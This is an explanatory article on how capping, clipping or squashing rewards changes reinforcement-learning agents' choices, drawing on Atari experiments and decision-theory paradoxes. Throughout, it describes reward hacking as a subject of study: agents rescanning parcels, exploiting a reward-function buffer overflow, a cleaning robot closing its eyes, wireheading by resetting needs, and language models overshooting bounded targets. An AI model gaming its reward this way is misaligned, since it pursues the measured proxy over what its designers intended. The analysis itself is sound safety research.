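# Bounded and clipped reward functions: what a cap on reward changes in an agent's behaviour

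## Bounded rewards and the worry they are meant to answer

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward, which its designer assigns to what happens. A bounded reward function has a fixed limit, so past a certain point, doing more of whatever earns reward earns nothing further. Designers set such limits for two largely unrelated reasons. Very large rewards can make learning unstable, and some AI safety researchers fear that a system pursuing an objective without limit may take extreme measures that nobody wanted. A limit restricts how much reward such a system can earn, but its effect on how the system earns it is harder to work out.

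### Agents, rewards and policies

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. For example, a warehouse robot might work in episodes of three steps and receive a reward of 1 for each parcel it brings to a loading bay. It can fetch one parcel per step from a near shelf, for a reward of 1 on each step. A trip to a far shelf takes the whole episode. The robot earns nothing on the first two steps, and on the third it brings back either eight parcels or none, because the shelf is empty half the time. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so it is 3 for the near shelf and either 8 or 0 for the far one. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, such as "always go near" or "always go far". Policies can be compared by their expected return, which is the sum of each possible return multiplied by its probability. The expected return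 is 3 for the near shelf and 4 for the far one, so an agent that maximises expected return goes to the far shelf.

Many designs also give later rewards less weight. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) defines the return from time t as r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) and so on until the game ends, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the near shelf is worth 2.71 and the far shelf 3.24. With γ at 0.5, the near shelf is worth 1.75 and the far shelf 1, so the near shelf becomes the better choice.

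The robot's designer wants parcels delivered intact to the right place, but the robot earns reward for something a machine can count, perhaps the number of scans at the bay. That count is a proxy reward, a measured stand-in for the goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations that some ordinary base policy encounters. The correlation can break down once an agent optimises the proxy, for example if the robot passes one parcel under the scanner again and again. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets high proxy reward in a way the designer did not intend.

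Proxies that cannot be hacked are rare. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and an agent can learn nothing from a constant reward. The theorem also covers a proxy with a cap on each step's reward, since that is still a reward function in their sense. But the theorem only concerns whether hacking is possible. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, one cannot tell from a proxy's hackability whether the policy that training produces will do good or harm. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unintended solutions found by AI systems, concludes that today's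 large pretrained models do not curtail such exploits, despite their apparent common sense, and often supply more sophisticated means for them.

### Three fears

The worry about an agent "chasing an unbounded objective" contains at least three separate fears, and a cap does not bear on them equally.

One worry is endless accumulation. If every parcel moved adds 1 to an agent's return and the episode never ends, the agent always has a reason to move another, and so to acquire more robots, trucks and warehouses. The standard illustration is the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Even if its reward counts paperclips correctly, the machine can do harm through what it uses up in making them.

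In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) looked for this pattern in language models. They described simple simulations to a model in text and let it choose numbers for 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In two of the four simulations, the model had to keep one or two drifting levels near a target. It gained a point for each unit it added, but once a level was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of the distance. The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then, in some runs, drove a level steadily past its range. The stated rewards cannot explain this, because overshooting lost far more points than it gained. The experiment is weak evidence about current systems, since it covered only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and old, and the researchers identified the patterns partly by reading logs. It does suggest that describing a bounded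 objective to a model is not enough to make it behave that way.

An agent may also gamble on long shots, because expected value multiplies payoff by probability and a large enough payoff can outweigh almost any odds. If a plan gives the warehouse robot one chance in a million of a return of ten million, its expected return is 10, which is higher than that of either shelf, even though the plan will almost certainly deliver nothing. The warehouse does not hold ten million parcels, but the reward is a number computed by a machine and need not correspond to real parcels. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a programming error by which data spill into memory meant for something else. The agent could use the error to obtain an extremely high reward, and would treat this as a strategy like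 any other. It need not accumulate anything to gamble in this way, since it may stake a single episode on a single attempt.

Finally, optimisation might push a proxy to extreme values, where it no longer tracks the goal. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office-cleaning robot whose success, under ordinary circumstances, may be proportional to how fast it uses up bleach. If the designer rewards bleach consumption, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. In this one, which it calls extremal, optimisation moves beyond the range in which proxy and goal go together, into a region that behaves very differently. Because the change can come abruptly as the optimiser grows stronger, it is harder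 to anticipate than an ordinary imperfect correlation.

How much damage optimising a proxy does depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how often very large discrepancies occur. Long tails favour the strong form. A cap on the proxy looks most valuable in that case, because the highest scores are then the least trustworthy.

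Much reward hacking involves no extreme reward values. The robot that scans one parcel three times earns 3, the same reward a robot working as intended earns at the near shelf.

### Ways of bounding a reward

A cap is an upper limit above which any further increase is ignored. A designer can put it on the reward for one step, on the return for a whole episode, or on utility, the more general measure of how much an agent values an outcome. The simplest formula is min(r, c), which leaves a reward r unchanged up to the limit c and replaces anything higher with c. It sets no lower limit, so penalties can still grow indefinitely. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tried min(r, 5.0) when training a language model on scores that a second network assigned to its answers.

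Clipping sets a limit at both ends. The formula clip(r, −1, 1) turns everything above 1 into 1 and everything below −1 into −1. Squashing passes the reward through a curve that flattens as it approaches a limit. The usual choice is the sigmoid, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), which rises with r, stays strictly between 0 and 1, and is steepest at r = 0. Fu and colleagues apply it to r − r_ref, the score of the model's answer minus the score of a reference answer, so that training begins on the steepest part of the curve. A pass/fail reward is the most restrictive, with only two possible values, such as 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 if it does not.

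The same four raw rewards come out very differently:

| Raw reward | min(r, 5) | clip(r, −1, 1) | Sigmoid of r | Pass/fail, with a pass at 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | −1 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 1 | just under 1 | 1 |

An agent saturates a reward when it reaches the cap and can gain nothing more. Clipping gives rewards of 3 and 1,600 the same value, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. The sigmoid still gives 1,600 a higher value, but the difference is less than 0.05, so the agent has only a small incentive to pursue the larger reward.

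A bound can also reverse a choice. If the warehouse designer caps the episode's return at 3, the eight parcels from the far shelf count as 3, and the expected return of going there falls from 4 to 1.5. The near shelf still gives 3 for certain, so the robot now chooses the near shelf.

### Two origins

Reward clipping entered deep reinforcement learning as an engineering convenience. Mnih and colleagues trained an agent to play Atari video games from screen images, using the change in the game's score as the reward. A neural network estimated the expected return of each action, and training reduced the squared difference between that estimate and a target, which was the reward just received plus the estimated value of what came next. The size of each adjustment to the network therefore depended on the size of the rewards, and scores differ enormously from game to game. The researchers wanted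 to use one network design and one set of training settings for all seven of their games, so they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training only. This limited the size of the errors and made it easier to use the same learning rate, which scales each adjustment, across games. They acknowledged the drawback that the agent could no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones.

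The group's better-known 2015 agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), also clipped rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) illustrate the effect with two games in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. In Pong the rewards already lie between −1 and 1, while in Ms. Pac-Man a single ghost can be worth 1,600 points, which DQN counted as 1. They also show that large rewards cause trouble because doubling the size of the learning targets quadruples the adjustments to the lower layers of an ordinary network. But they object that clipping changes the objective and sometimes leads to qualitatively different play. Neither this objection nor the reasoning in favour of clipping concerned safety.

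*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, briefly makes the safety argument for capping rewards as one of ten preliminary ideas against reward hacking. It says that capping the maximum possible reward may be an effective solution in some cases, because it can prevent extreme strategies with a low probability and a high payoff. With a cap, a reward that a buffer overflow has corrupted to ten million is worth no more than the best legitimate reward.

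"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives two reservations about capping reward. First, a cap cannot prevent strategies like that of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no messes and closes its eyes. The robot earns no more this way than it would for a clean office, so a cap high enough to allow the reward for cleaning also allows the reward for closing its eyes. Second, the designer might need to cap total reward rather than reward at each time step. Elsewhere, the paper mentions a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and makes new ones so that it can clean more. A cap on each step would not stop it from collecting a modest reward indefinitely.

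Ten years later, the belief that a bound protects a reward from exploitation is still common enough to be worth testing. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the task reward, the agents received a reward for reducing the combined strength of three simulated needs that grew over time. This strength started at 0.75, and the reward at each step equalled the drop in it. The need-based rewards over an episode therefore added up to the starting strength minus the final strength, and could never exceed 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all the needs to zero. Using it is a form of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing the task.

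Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the extra action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Yet giving up on the task was never the best policy. Metoyer checked 200 sampled layouts after the experiments and found that each had a route to the goal that earned more than 0.75 in total. The best policy would have pressed the reset once or twice and then gone to the goal. The trained agents instead acted almost at random, and a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to make them learn the task in every run. The result comes from one learning algorithm in toy environments, but it means that a bound should be judged both by which policies it makes best and by what a learning algorithm does when trained on it. Both judgments require asking which of the three fears a cap addresses (endless accumulation, gambles on long shots, or extreme values of a proxy) and what it leaves an agent free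 to do before reaching the limit.

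## Capping each step or capping the total

A designer can cap the reward for each step or the total for an episode, and this choice can matter more than the height of the cap. Suppose an agent can follow either of two policies, with no discounting. Policy A earns 100 on the first step, and the episode ends there. Policy B earns 1 on each of 20 steps. Without a cap, A earns more, 100 to 20. If the designer clips each step's reward at 1, A earns 1 and B still earns 20, so B earns more. If the designer instead caps the episode's total at 10, both policies earn 10, and the agent's choice between them has to depend on something other than reward (a later section deals with such ties).

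The per-step cap reversed the order of the two policies, while the cap on the total made them tie. In general, a policy that is certain to earn the higher total can never have the lower capped total, because min(x, C) never falls as x rises. A per-step cap can reverse the order even then, because the amount it removes from each policy depends on how that policy's reward is spread over time. When outcomes are uncertain, a capped total can also reverse a choice, as it did for the warehouse robot, whose even chance of eight parcels became worth less than three certain ones. That cap applied to each episode's return before averaging. A cap on the expected return works differently and belongs with the agents that stop at "good enough".

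### What a per-step cap encourages

With a cap of 1 on each step, the warehouse robot's near shelf is still worth 3, because it brings one parcel per step. The far shelf brings eight parcels at once or none, so its expected return falls from 4 to 0.5. If the robot could hand over the eight parcels on eight separate steps, they would count as 8. A per-step cap therefore gives the agent a reason to split a large delivery into small ones, whether or not this helps anyone. Van Hasselt and colleagues say that an agent with clipped rewards optimises how often it is rewarded instead of the sum of its rewards. This is strictly true only if every nonzero reward is at least as large as the cap, because smaller rewards pass through unchanged.

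A per-step cap also limits the discounted return. If the agent receives the cap c on every step forever, its return is

G = c + γc + γ²c + γ³c + …

If each step's reward is capped at c, the largest possible discounted total is G = c + γc + γ²c + …, where γ is the discount factor. Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so G = c + γG, and therefore G = c/(1 − γ). This limit is 100c when γ is 0.99 and 1,000c when γ is 0.999, so it depends heavily on γ as well as c. Without discounting, the total has no limit in an episode that never ends.

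The agent's return approaches this limit but never reaches it. After T steps at the cap, the return is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, 20 steps give 18.2c, 69 steps give about half the limit, and 459 steps give 99% of it. With γ at 0.999, the agent needs 693 steps for half and about 4,600 for 99%. Each further step at the cap adds to the return, so the agent has an incentive to prolong the episode and collect reward on as many steps as possible. Policy A loses under the per-step cap because it collects one reward and then has no steps left.

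A per-step cap would not stop a cleaning robot from making new messes to clean up, because it could keep earning reward for each one. Amodei and colleagues warn more generally that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward by hacking will not be inclined to stop. Under a cap on the total, the agent has no further incentive to continue once its total reward reaches the cap.

### Keeping count of a capped total

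A capped total has a complication of its own, which is that the value of a reward depends on what the agent has already earned. Let S be the running sum of rewards so far and C the cap. The next reward r then adds

min(S + r, C) − min(S, C)

to the capped return. With C at 10, a reward of 3 adds 3 if the agent has earned nothing yet, 1 if it has earned 9, and nothing if it has earned 10. Over a whole episode these additions sum to min(total, C), as they should.

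Most reinforcement learning algorithms choose an action based on the current situation, assuming it contains everything relevant to future reward. Under a cap on total reward, a warehouse robot's best action can also depend on how much it has already earned, even if the warehouse looks the same. Suppose the total is capped at 10, and the robot can either collect three parcels for certain or take an even chance of eight or none. If it has earned nothing, the certain option gives 3 and the gamble gives 4 on average. If it has already earned 7, the certain option brings the total to 10, while the gamble either brings it to 10 or leaves it at 7, for an average of 8.5. The robot should gamble in the first case and take the certain option in the second. To do so, it needs the running total as an input, or a memory from which it can work out the total. If the cap applies to the discounted return,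 the robot also needs to know how many steps have passed, because that determines how much the next reward will count.

If the reward includes penalties, the designer must also choose when to cap the total. Suppose the cap is 10 and applies once, at the end of the episode. An agent that has earned 15 can take a penalty of 3 and still finish with 12, which counts as 10. The agent therefore has a reason to earn more than 10 as insurance against later penalties, which restores some of the incentive to accumulate reward. The designer can avoid this by capping the running sum at 10 after every step, so that anything earned beyond 10 is lost at once. The same penalty then lowers the sum to 7, and the agent must earn the 3 back. Under this rule the order of events matters, because a penalty before the agent reaches the cap may not affect the final total, while the same penalty on the last step lowers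 it by the full 3.

A cap on the total also limits reward only within the period it covers. If a robot's cap is 10 and its count resets every morning, it can earn 3,650 over a year. The daily cap then works as a per-step cap with day-long steps, so a robot that plans a year ahead again has an incentive to keep collecting reward for more days.

### Hard caps and curves

Unlike a hard cap, a squashing curve always leaves something to gain. The curve 1 − exp(−x), where x is the reward or the total, approaches 1. It is 0.9933 when x is 5 and 0.99995 when x is 10, so raising x from 5 to 10 adds 0.0067. Raising x from 10 to 20 adds about 0.00005.

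An agent that maximises this curve will go from 5 to 10 if there is no penalty for doing so, however small the gain. It will even risk ending at 0 to reach 10, as long as the probability of ending at 0 is below about 0.67%. To make the agent stop, the designer has to penalise the use of effort or resources. With a penalty of k for each unit of x, the agent stops at x = ln(1/k), where the slope of the curve, exp(−x), has fallen to k. A penalty of 0.01 stops it at 4.6 and a penalty of 0.001 at 6.9. The stopping point changes slowly with the penalty, which helps a designer who can only guess the right value.

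Rounding somewhat blurs the distinction between a smooth bound and a hard cap. In 32-bit arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, 1 − exp(−x) rounds to exactly 1 once x passes about 17, so the curve becomes an unintended hard cap beyond that point.

A curve raises the same question of placement as a hard cap. The two policies from the start of this section compare as follows:

| Treatment of reward | Policy A (100 once) | Policy B (1 on each of 20 steps) | Better policy |
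|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 20 | A |
| Each step clipped at 1 | 1 | 20 | B |
| Total capped at 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 1 − exp(−x) on each step | just under 1 | 12.64 | B |
| 1 − exp(−x) on the total | just under 1 | just under 1 | A, by two billionths |

When applied to the total, the curve preserves the original order where the hard cap produced a tie. But the difference is so small that almost any other consideration would outweigh it, and it disappears in 32-bit arithmetic.

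### Clipping penalties

Clipping usually limits penalties as well as positive rewards, but discussions of safety have given the lower limit much less attention. Suppose a policy earns 1 on each of five steps and then causes an accident with a penalty of 100. Its return is −95, so an agent would do better to do nothing, for a return of 0. If the designer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the penalty for the accident shrinks to 1 and the policy's return rises to 4. The agent now prefers this policy to doing nothing. A single rewarded step is enough to offset the accident, which would have taken a hundred before clipping. Clipping also gives a scratch with a penalty of 1 and a fire with a penalty of 100 the same reward of −1.

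Clipping can also make an agent seek an early end to an episode. If a task takes 20 steps and each step gives a reward of −1, finishing it gives −20. Crashing at once gives −100, which is much worse. Clipping raises the crash's reward to −1, so crashing becomes the better choice. The agent gains from short episodes when clipped rewards are negative and from long ones when they are positive, as in the A and B example.

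The upper and lower limits need not be the same distance from zero. The formula min(r, c) leaves penalties at full size, and a designer can also set a lower limit much further from zero than the upper one. The maximum discounted return helps the designer choose that lower limit. If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, the maximum is 100, so an immediate penalty larger than 100 outweighs any possible future benefit. But leaving penalties unlimited brings back the problems that clipping was meant to solve. Training becomes unstable, and a tiny chance of an enormous loss can dominate the agent's choices, just as a tiny chance of an enormous gain can.

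Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Return-based Scaling* that the score counter in the Atari game Asterix has only six digits and returns to zero at 1,000,000. An agent that takes the change in score as its reward therefore loses a million points in one step. This event is rare, but it disrupts the training of any agent that learns from raw scores. In one of their experiments, an agent using a scaling method that adapted quickly to recent rewards collapsed repeatedly. Clipping makes the loss harmless to training by turning it into −1, but it also leaves the agent with almost no reason to learn the best policy, which Schaul and colleagues point out is to stop scoring just before the counter resets. The reset in Asterix harms nobody, but clipping would shrink the penalty for a real disaster in the same way.

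### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Most of the experimental evidence on per-step clipping comes from Atari games. The agents are old and small, so the evidence is mainly historical, but the games show clearly how clipping changes which policy is best. Bowling is the simplest case. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) considers a version with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins knocked down. Once the designer clips the reward to 1, a strike earns no more than a single pin, so every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal.

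The first large comparison was the 2016 study by van Hasselt and colleagues, who wanted to remove clipping without losing the stable training it provided. Their method, Pop-Art, rescales each learning target by subtracting a running mean and dividing by a running standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the last layer of the network so that the predicted values stay the same. This way, the network always learns from numbers of moderate size, while the agent still pursues the true score.

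The researchers tested three versions of Double DQN, a refinement of the DQN agent. Double DQN picks the next action with one network and evaluates it with an older copy. One version clipped rewards, one used raw rewards, and one used raw rewards with Pop-Art. Each version learned 57 games separately, with 200 million frames per game. The researchers then evaluated the best agent for each game on 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. To compare games, they expressed scores relative to a human player's score and the score from random play.

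The researchers also measured how much update sizes differed between games, the problem that had led Mnih and colleagues to clip rewards. Across 95% of the games, the typical update size varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards, almost four with clipping, and less than two with Pop-Art.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, with a median difference of +0.4% and a mean difference of +34%. The median suggests that clipping hardly matters, but it conceals large changes in both directions:

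| Game | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards with Pop-Art | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 | 2,413 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
| Bowling | 68 | 102 | 161 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.6 | 14.6 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 | 17,668 |

Clipping leaves Pong's small rewards unchanged, so the game serves as a control, and the two agents scored almost the same on it. The mean of +34% deserves little weight. Under the scaling formula in the paper's appendix, the fall in the Video Pinball score alone would lower the average over all 57 games by more than 300 percentage points, so the reported figure must use a different scaling.

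In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 or more, according to Van Hasselt and colleagues. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives 10 points for a dot and 100 for a cherry. Clipping reduces all of these rewards to 1. As equal rewards would suggest, the clipped agent did not favour ghosts over pellets, whereas the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored almost twice as much.

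In Time Pilot, by contrast, the clipped agent scored higher in the long run. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and takes the player to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, both agents took account only of rewards within the next dozen or so seconds, so the Pop-Art agent gave the quick points for the mothership full weight and the longer-term consequences almost none. Both agents were pursuing near-term rewards rather than the final score itself. In Time Pilot, pursuing frequent rewards, as the clipped agent did, happened to produce a higher final score than pursuing raw points.

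### Separating the two effects of clipping

The 2016 comparison changed two things at once. Replacing clipping with Pop-Art alters both what the agent pursues and how large its updates are, so a difference in score may come from either. A later experiment by Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, comes closer to separating them. They trained one agent to play all 57 games, with and without clipping, and with and without Pop-Art. The underlying system, IMPALA, runs many copies of a game at once and sends the experience to a single learner. Scores are medians across games, where 100% matches a human player:

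| | Clipped rewards | Raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA alone | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without Pop-Art, removing the clip stopped the agent from learning at least half of the games, but with Pop-Art it lowered the median score by less than four percentage points. Most of the benefit of clipping in this experiment therefore came from keeping the updates to a manageable size, which Pop-Art's rescaling did without changing the objective. The gap with Pop-Art was somewhat larger, 101.5% to 93.7%, when test games began from positions that human players had reached. The medians don't measure how much the agent's behaviour changed in individual games, and the 2016 results suggest that it may have changed a great deal.

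Other experiments found a larger advantage for clipping. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained a different kind of agent separately on each game, with eight runs per game. Agents trained on raw rewards without rescaling again did very badly, but clipping had a significantly higher median score than Pop-Art. Pop-Art still did much better in some games, including Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor policy. The researchers concluded that clipping probably helps for reasons besides scale, and that pursuing frequent rewards is a very good rule of thumb in many Atari games. They left open whether clipping also helps by changing how the agent explores or how much risk it takes.

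The same study then tested its agents on 28 simulated physical control tasks, where an agent with adaptive components outperformed one with the usual Atari heuristics, which include reward clipping. The rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, so clipping them at −1 and 1 changes nothing, and the difference must come from the other components rather than from clipping.

Schaul and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on Atari in 2021. They compared ways of scaling a strong agent's learning on all 57 games, with one run of a billion frames per game, and clipping gave the highest mean score. They still call clipping problematic because the agent can't tell large rewards from small ones, and they say it makes some games impossible to solve, including Bowling and Skiing. They attribute its success to the fact that many Atari games happen to reward collecting points steadily, whatever their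 size. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, the standard example of what clipping loses, they found that a policy pursuing clipped rewards could reach the higher total score. The advantage of hunting ghosts in the 2016 study therefore depended on the agent and its training as well as on the game.

These results support clipping as a training heuristic for games designed to give small rewards along the way to success. They give little reason to expect clipping to work as well where a few large rewards or penalties matter most. In a task with one valuable outcome and many trivial ones, the clipped agent would pursue the trivial ones, like the first policies described in this section.

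### What later agents used instead

Many later agents squash their estimates of value and leave the rewards alone. Pohlen and colleagues introduced the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

where z is an estimated return. For large returns it grows roughly like a square root, with a small linear term added. The network learns h of the return. To form a new learning target, the algorithm converts the network's estimate for the next step back to the original scale, discounts it, adds the reward and applies h again. A return of 1 becomes 0.42, a return of 20 becomes 3.78 and a return of 100 becomes 10.05. Policy A therefore stays ahead of policy B. The function has no upper limit, so this is compression and not a cap.

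Pohlen and colleagues prove that squashing leaves the best policy unchanged in environments without chance. Where chance is involved, averaging squashed values can change which action the agent prefers. If the warehouse robot's far shelf holds seven parcels half the time and none otherwise, and there is no discounting, its expected return is 3.5, against 3 for the near shelf. After squashing, the far shelf is worth half of h(7), or 0.95, and the near shelf is worth h(3), or 1.03, so the robot now prefers the certain parcels. Squashing was introduced to make learning stable, but here it also makes the robot somewhat averse to risk.

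The full agent combined squashing with a discount factor of 0.999 and recordings of expert human play, and it beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. Because all three changed together, this result does not show how much squashing contributed. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) reports that squashing became the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari and that Agent57, the leading Atari agent at the time, used it.

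Dann and Thangarajah propose splitting each reward into several parts, each between −1 and 1, with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5. The network predicts a separate return for each part, none of which can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the agent takes their weighted sum to recover the full value. With 21 parts, the method covers rewards of more than a million. They designed it for tasks in which rewards grow as the agent progresses. In a version of Pong where the reward doubled with every point the player had scored, the new method made considerable progress, while both Pop-Art and squashed targets essentially failed because the large late rewards outweighed the small early ones that the agent had to earn first.

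All of these alternatives to clipping, including Pop-Art and squashed targets, stabilize training by keeping the numbers inside the learning algorithm small, but the agent still pursues an unbounded score. Unlike clipping, they don't limit what the agent can gain from a single event, so a designer who wants that limit for safety has to add it separately.

By 2021 the original reason for clipping had also weakened. Schaul and colleagues' agent did about as well when trained on raw rewards without special scaling as it did with their new method, mainly because Adam, a widely used training algorithm, already adjusts the size of each update. Clipping nevertheless remained common in Atari research, and some agents combined clipped and raw rewards. One version of Schaul and colleagues' agent learned ten estimates of value, five from clipped and five from raw rewards, each with a different discount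 factor. Before each episode, a selection rule chose which estimate to follow, based on which had led to the highest unclipped scores.

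## Why a cap stops gambles on tiny chances of huge rewards

Unlike Pop-Art and squashed value estimates, a cap on total reward removes the incentive to stake everything on one enormous, improbable reward. If an agent's utility always lies between 0 and c, an outcome with probability p can add at most p × c to its expected utility.

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 10 and a one-in-a-million chance of a billion, with nothing if it loses. Without a cap, the gamble has an expected value of 1,000, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes it and almost certainly gets nothing. With a cap of 100, the billion counts as 100 and the gamble's expected value falls to 0.0001, so the agent takes the certain 10.

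The cap does not have to be tight, since the agent refuses this gamble under any cap below ten million. In general, an agent with a cap of c prefers a sure utility u to any gamble whose chance of success is below u/c, however large the prize. The protection therefore depends on how much the agent can get safely. If its best safe option were worth only 0.00001, it would take the one-in-a-million chance even under a cap of 100.

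The calculation holds only if reward also has a lower limit, which min(r, c) does not set. With a cap of 100, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion still reduces expected reward by 1,000, which is more than the agent can gain from any outcome.

### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The game pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. A payoff of 2ⁿ has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected payoff, and the total is infinite. An agent that maximises expected payoff would pay any finite sum to play, even though it would win 4 or less in three games out of four. If the payoff is capped at 1,024, the expected payoff is 11, and if it is capped at about a million, the expected payoff is about 21.

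Even if extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, someone can replace the original game's money payoffs with larger ones whose utilities double each time, as long as utility has no upper limit. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces this observation back at least to Menger in 1934. Compressing rewards without capping them is therefore not enough. An agent that maximised the average of Pohlen and colleagues' function h would still value the original game infinitely, because the term 0.01z alone adds 0.01 to the average for every possible length of the game.

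In Pascal's mugging, the outcome depends on a stranger's word instead of a coin. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* traces the thought experiment to a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, whose utility function is unbounded. The mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for his wallet, and calculates that Pascal would gain an expected surplus of nearly 100 units of utility. If a happy day counts as one unit, this implies that Pascal puts the chance of the mugger delivering at about one in ten quadrillion. Every quantity in the mugging is finite, unlike in Pascal's wager, the older argument for believing in God, which relies on an infinite reward in heaven.

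The mugger can multiply his promise by a thousand by changing one word, and the promise need not become a thousand times less believable. Pascal therefore can't count on his doubts growing as fast as the promise. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a forum post in favour of bounded utility, objects that anyone can extract money from an agent that gives in. With a cap of a million happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day, or about nine microseconds of happiness, so Pascal keeps his wallet. In Yudkowsky's version the mugger makes a threat, so Pascal also needs a lower limit.

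### McGee's argument from a sure loss

The philosopher Vann McGee argued in 1999 that an agent with unbounded utility can also be led into a sure loss. He described a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together lose whatever happens. His argument applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and recognises infinitely many possibilities, such as every possible number of tosses before a coin lands tails. No outcome needs infinite utility. As the blog post *Trust in Bayes* notes, utility only has to grow without limit, and it need not be proportional to anything.

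*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) restates the bets with a fair coin and a bookmaker called Ivan. The amounts below are in units of utility, and a bet is void if neither of its conditions occurs.

| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the coin never lands tails | 3 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 if the first tails is on toss 1 | 9 if it is on toss 2 | 0.25 |
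| 3 | 10 if the first tails is on toss 2 | 21 if it is on toss 3 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 22 if the first tails is on toss 3 | 45 if it is on toss 4 | 0.0625 |

The series continues forever, and every bet in it has a positive expected value. If the first tails comes on toss n, the agent wins bet n and loses bet n + 1, and the loss is 1 unit larger than the win. If the coin never lands tails, the agent loses 1 on the first bet. An agent that takes every bet is therefore certain to lose 1, even though the expected values of the separate bets add up to 2.

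An agent that takes only the first ten bets has an expected gain of almost 2, but it loses 1 with a probability of 511/512. The expected gain comes from a 1/1,024 chance of winning 3,069. Each further bet makes the win larger and less likely, and an agent that takes infinitely many bets has no chance of winning. If gains above 100 count as 100, the agent stops after the fifth bet, because the sixth offers a 1/64 chance of a gain that counts as 100 and a 1/32 chance of losing 94.

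McGee conceded that nobody can place infinitely many bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes his reply that it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices to make.

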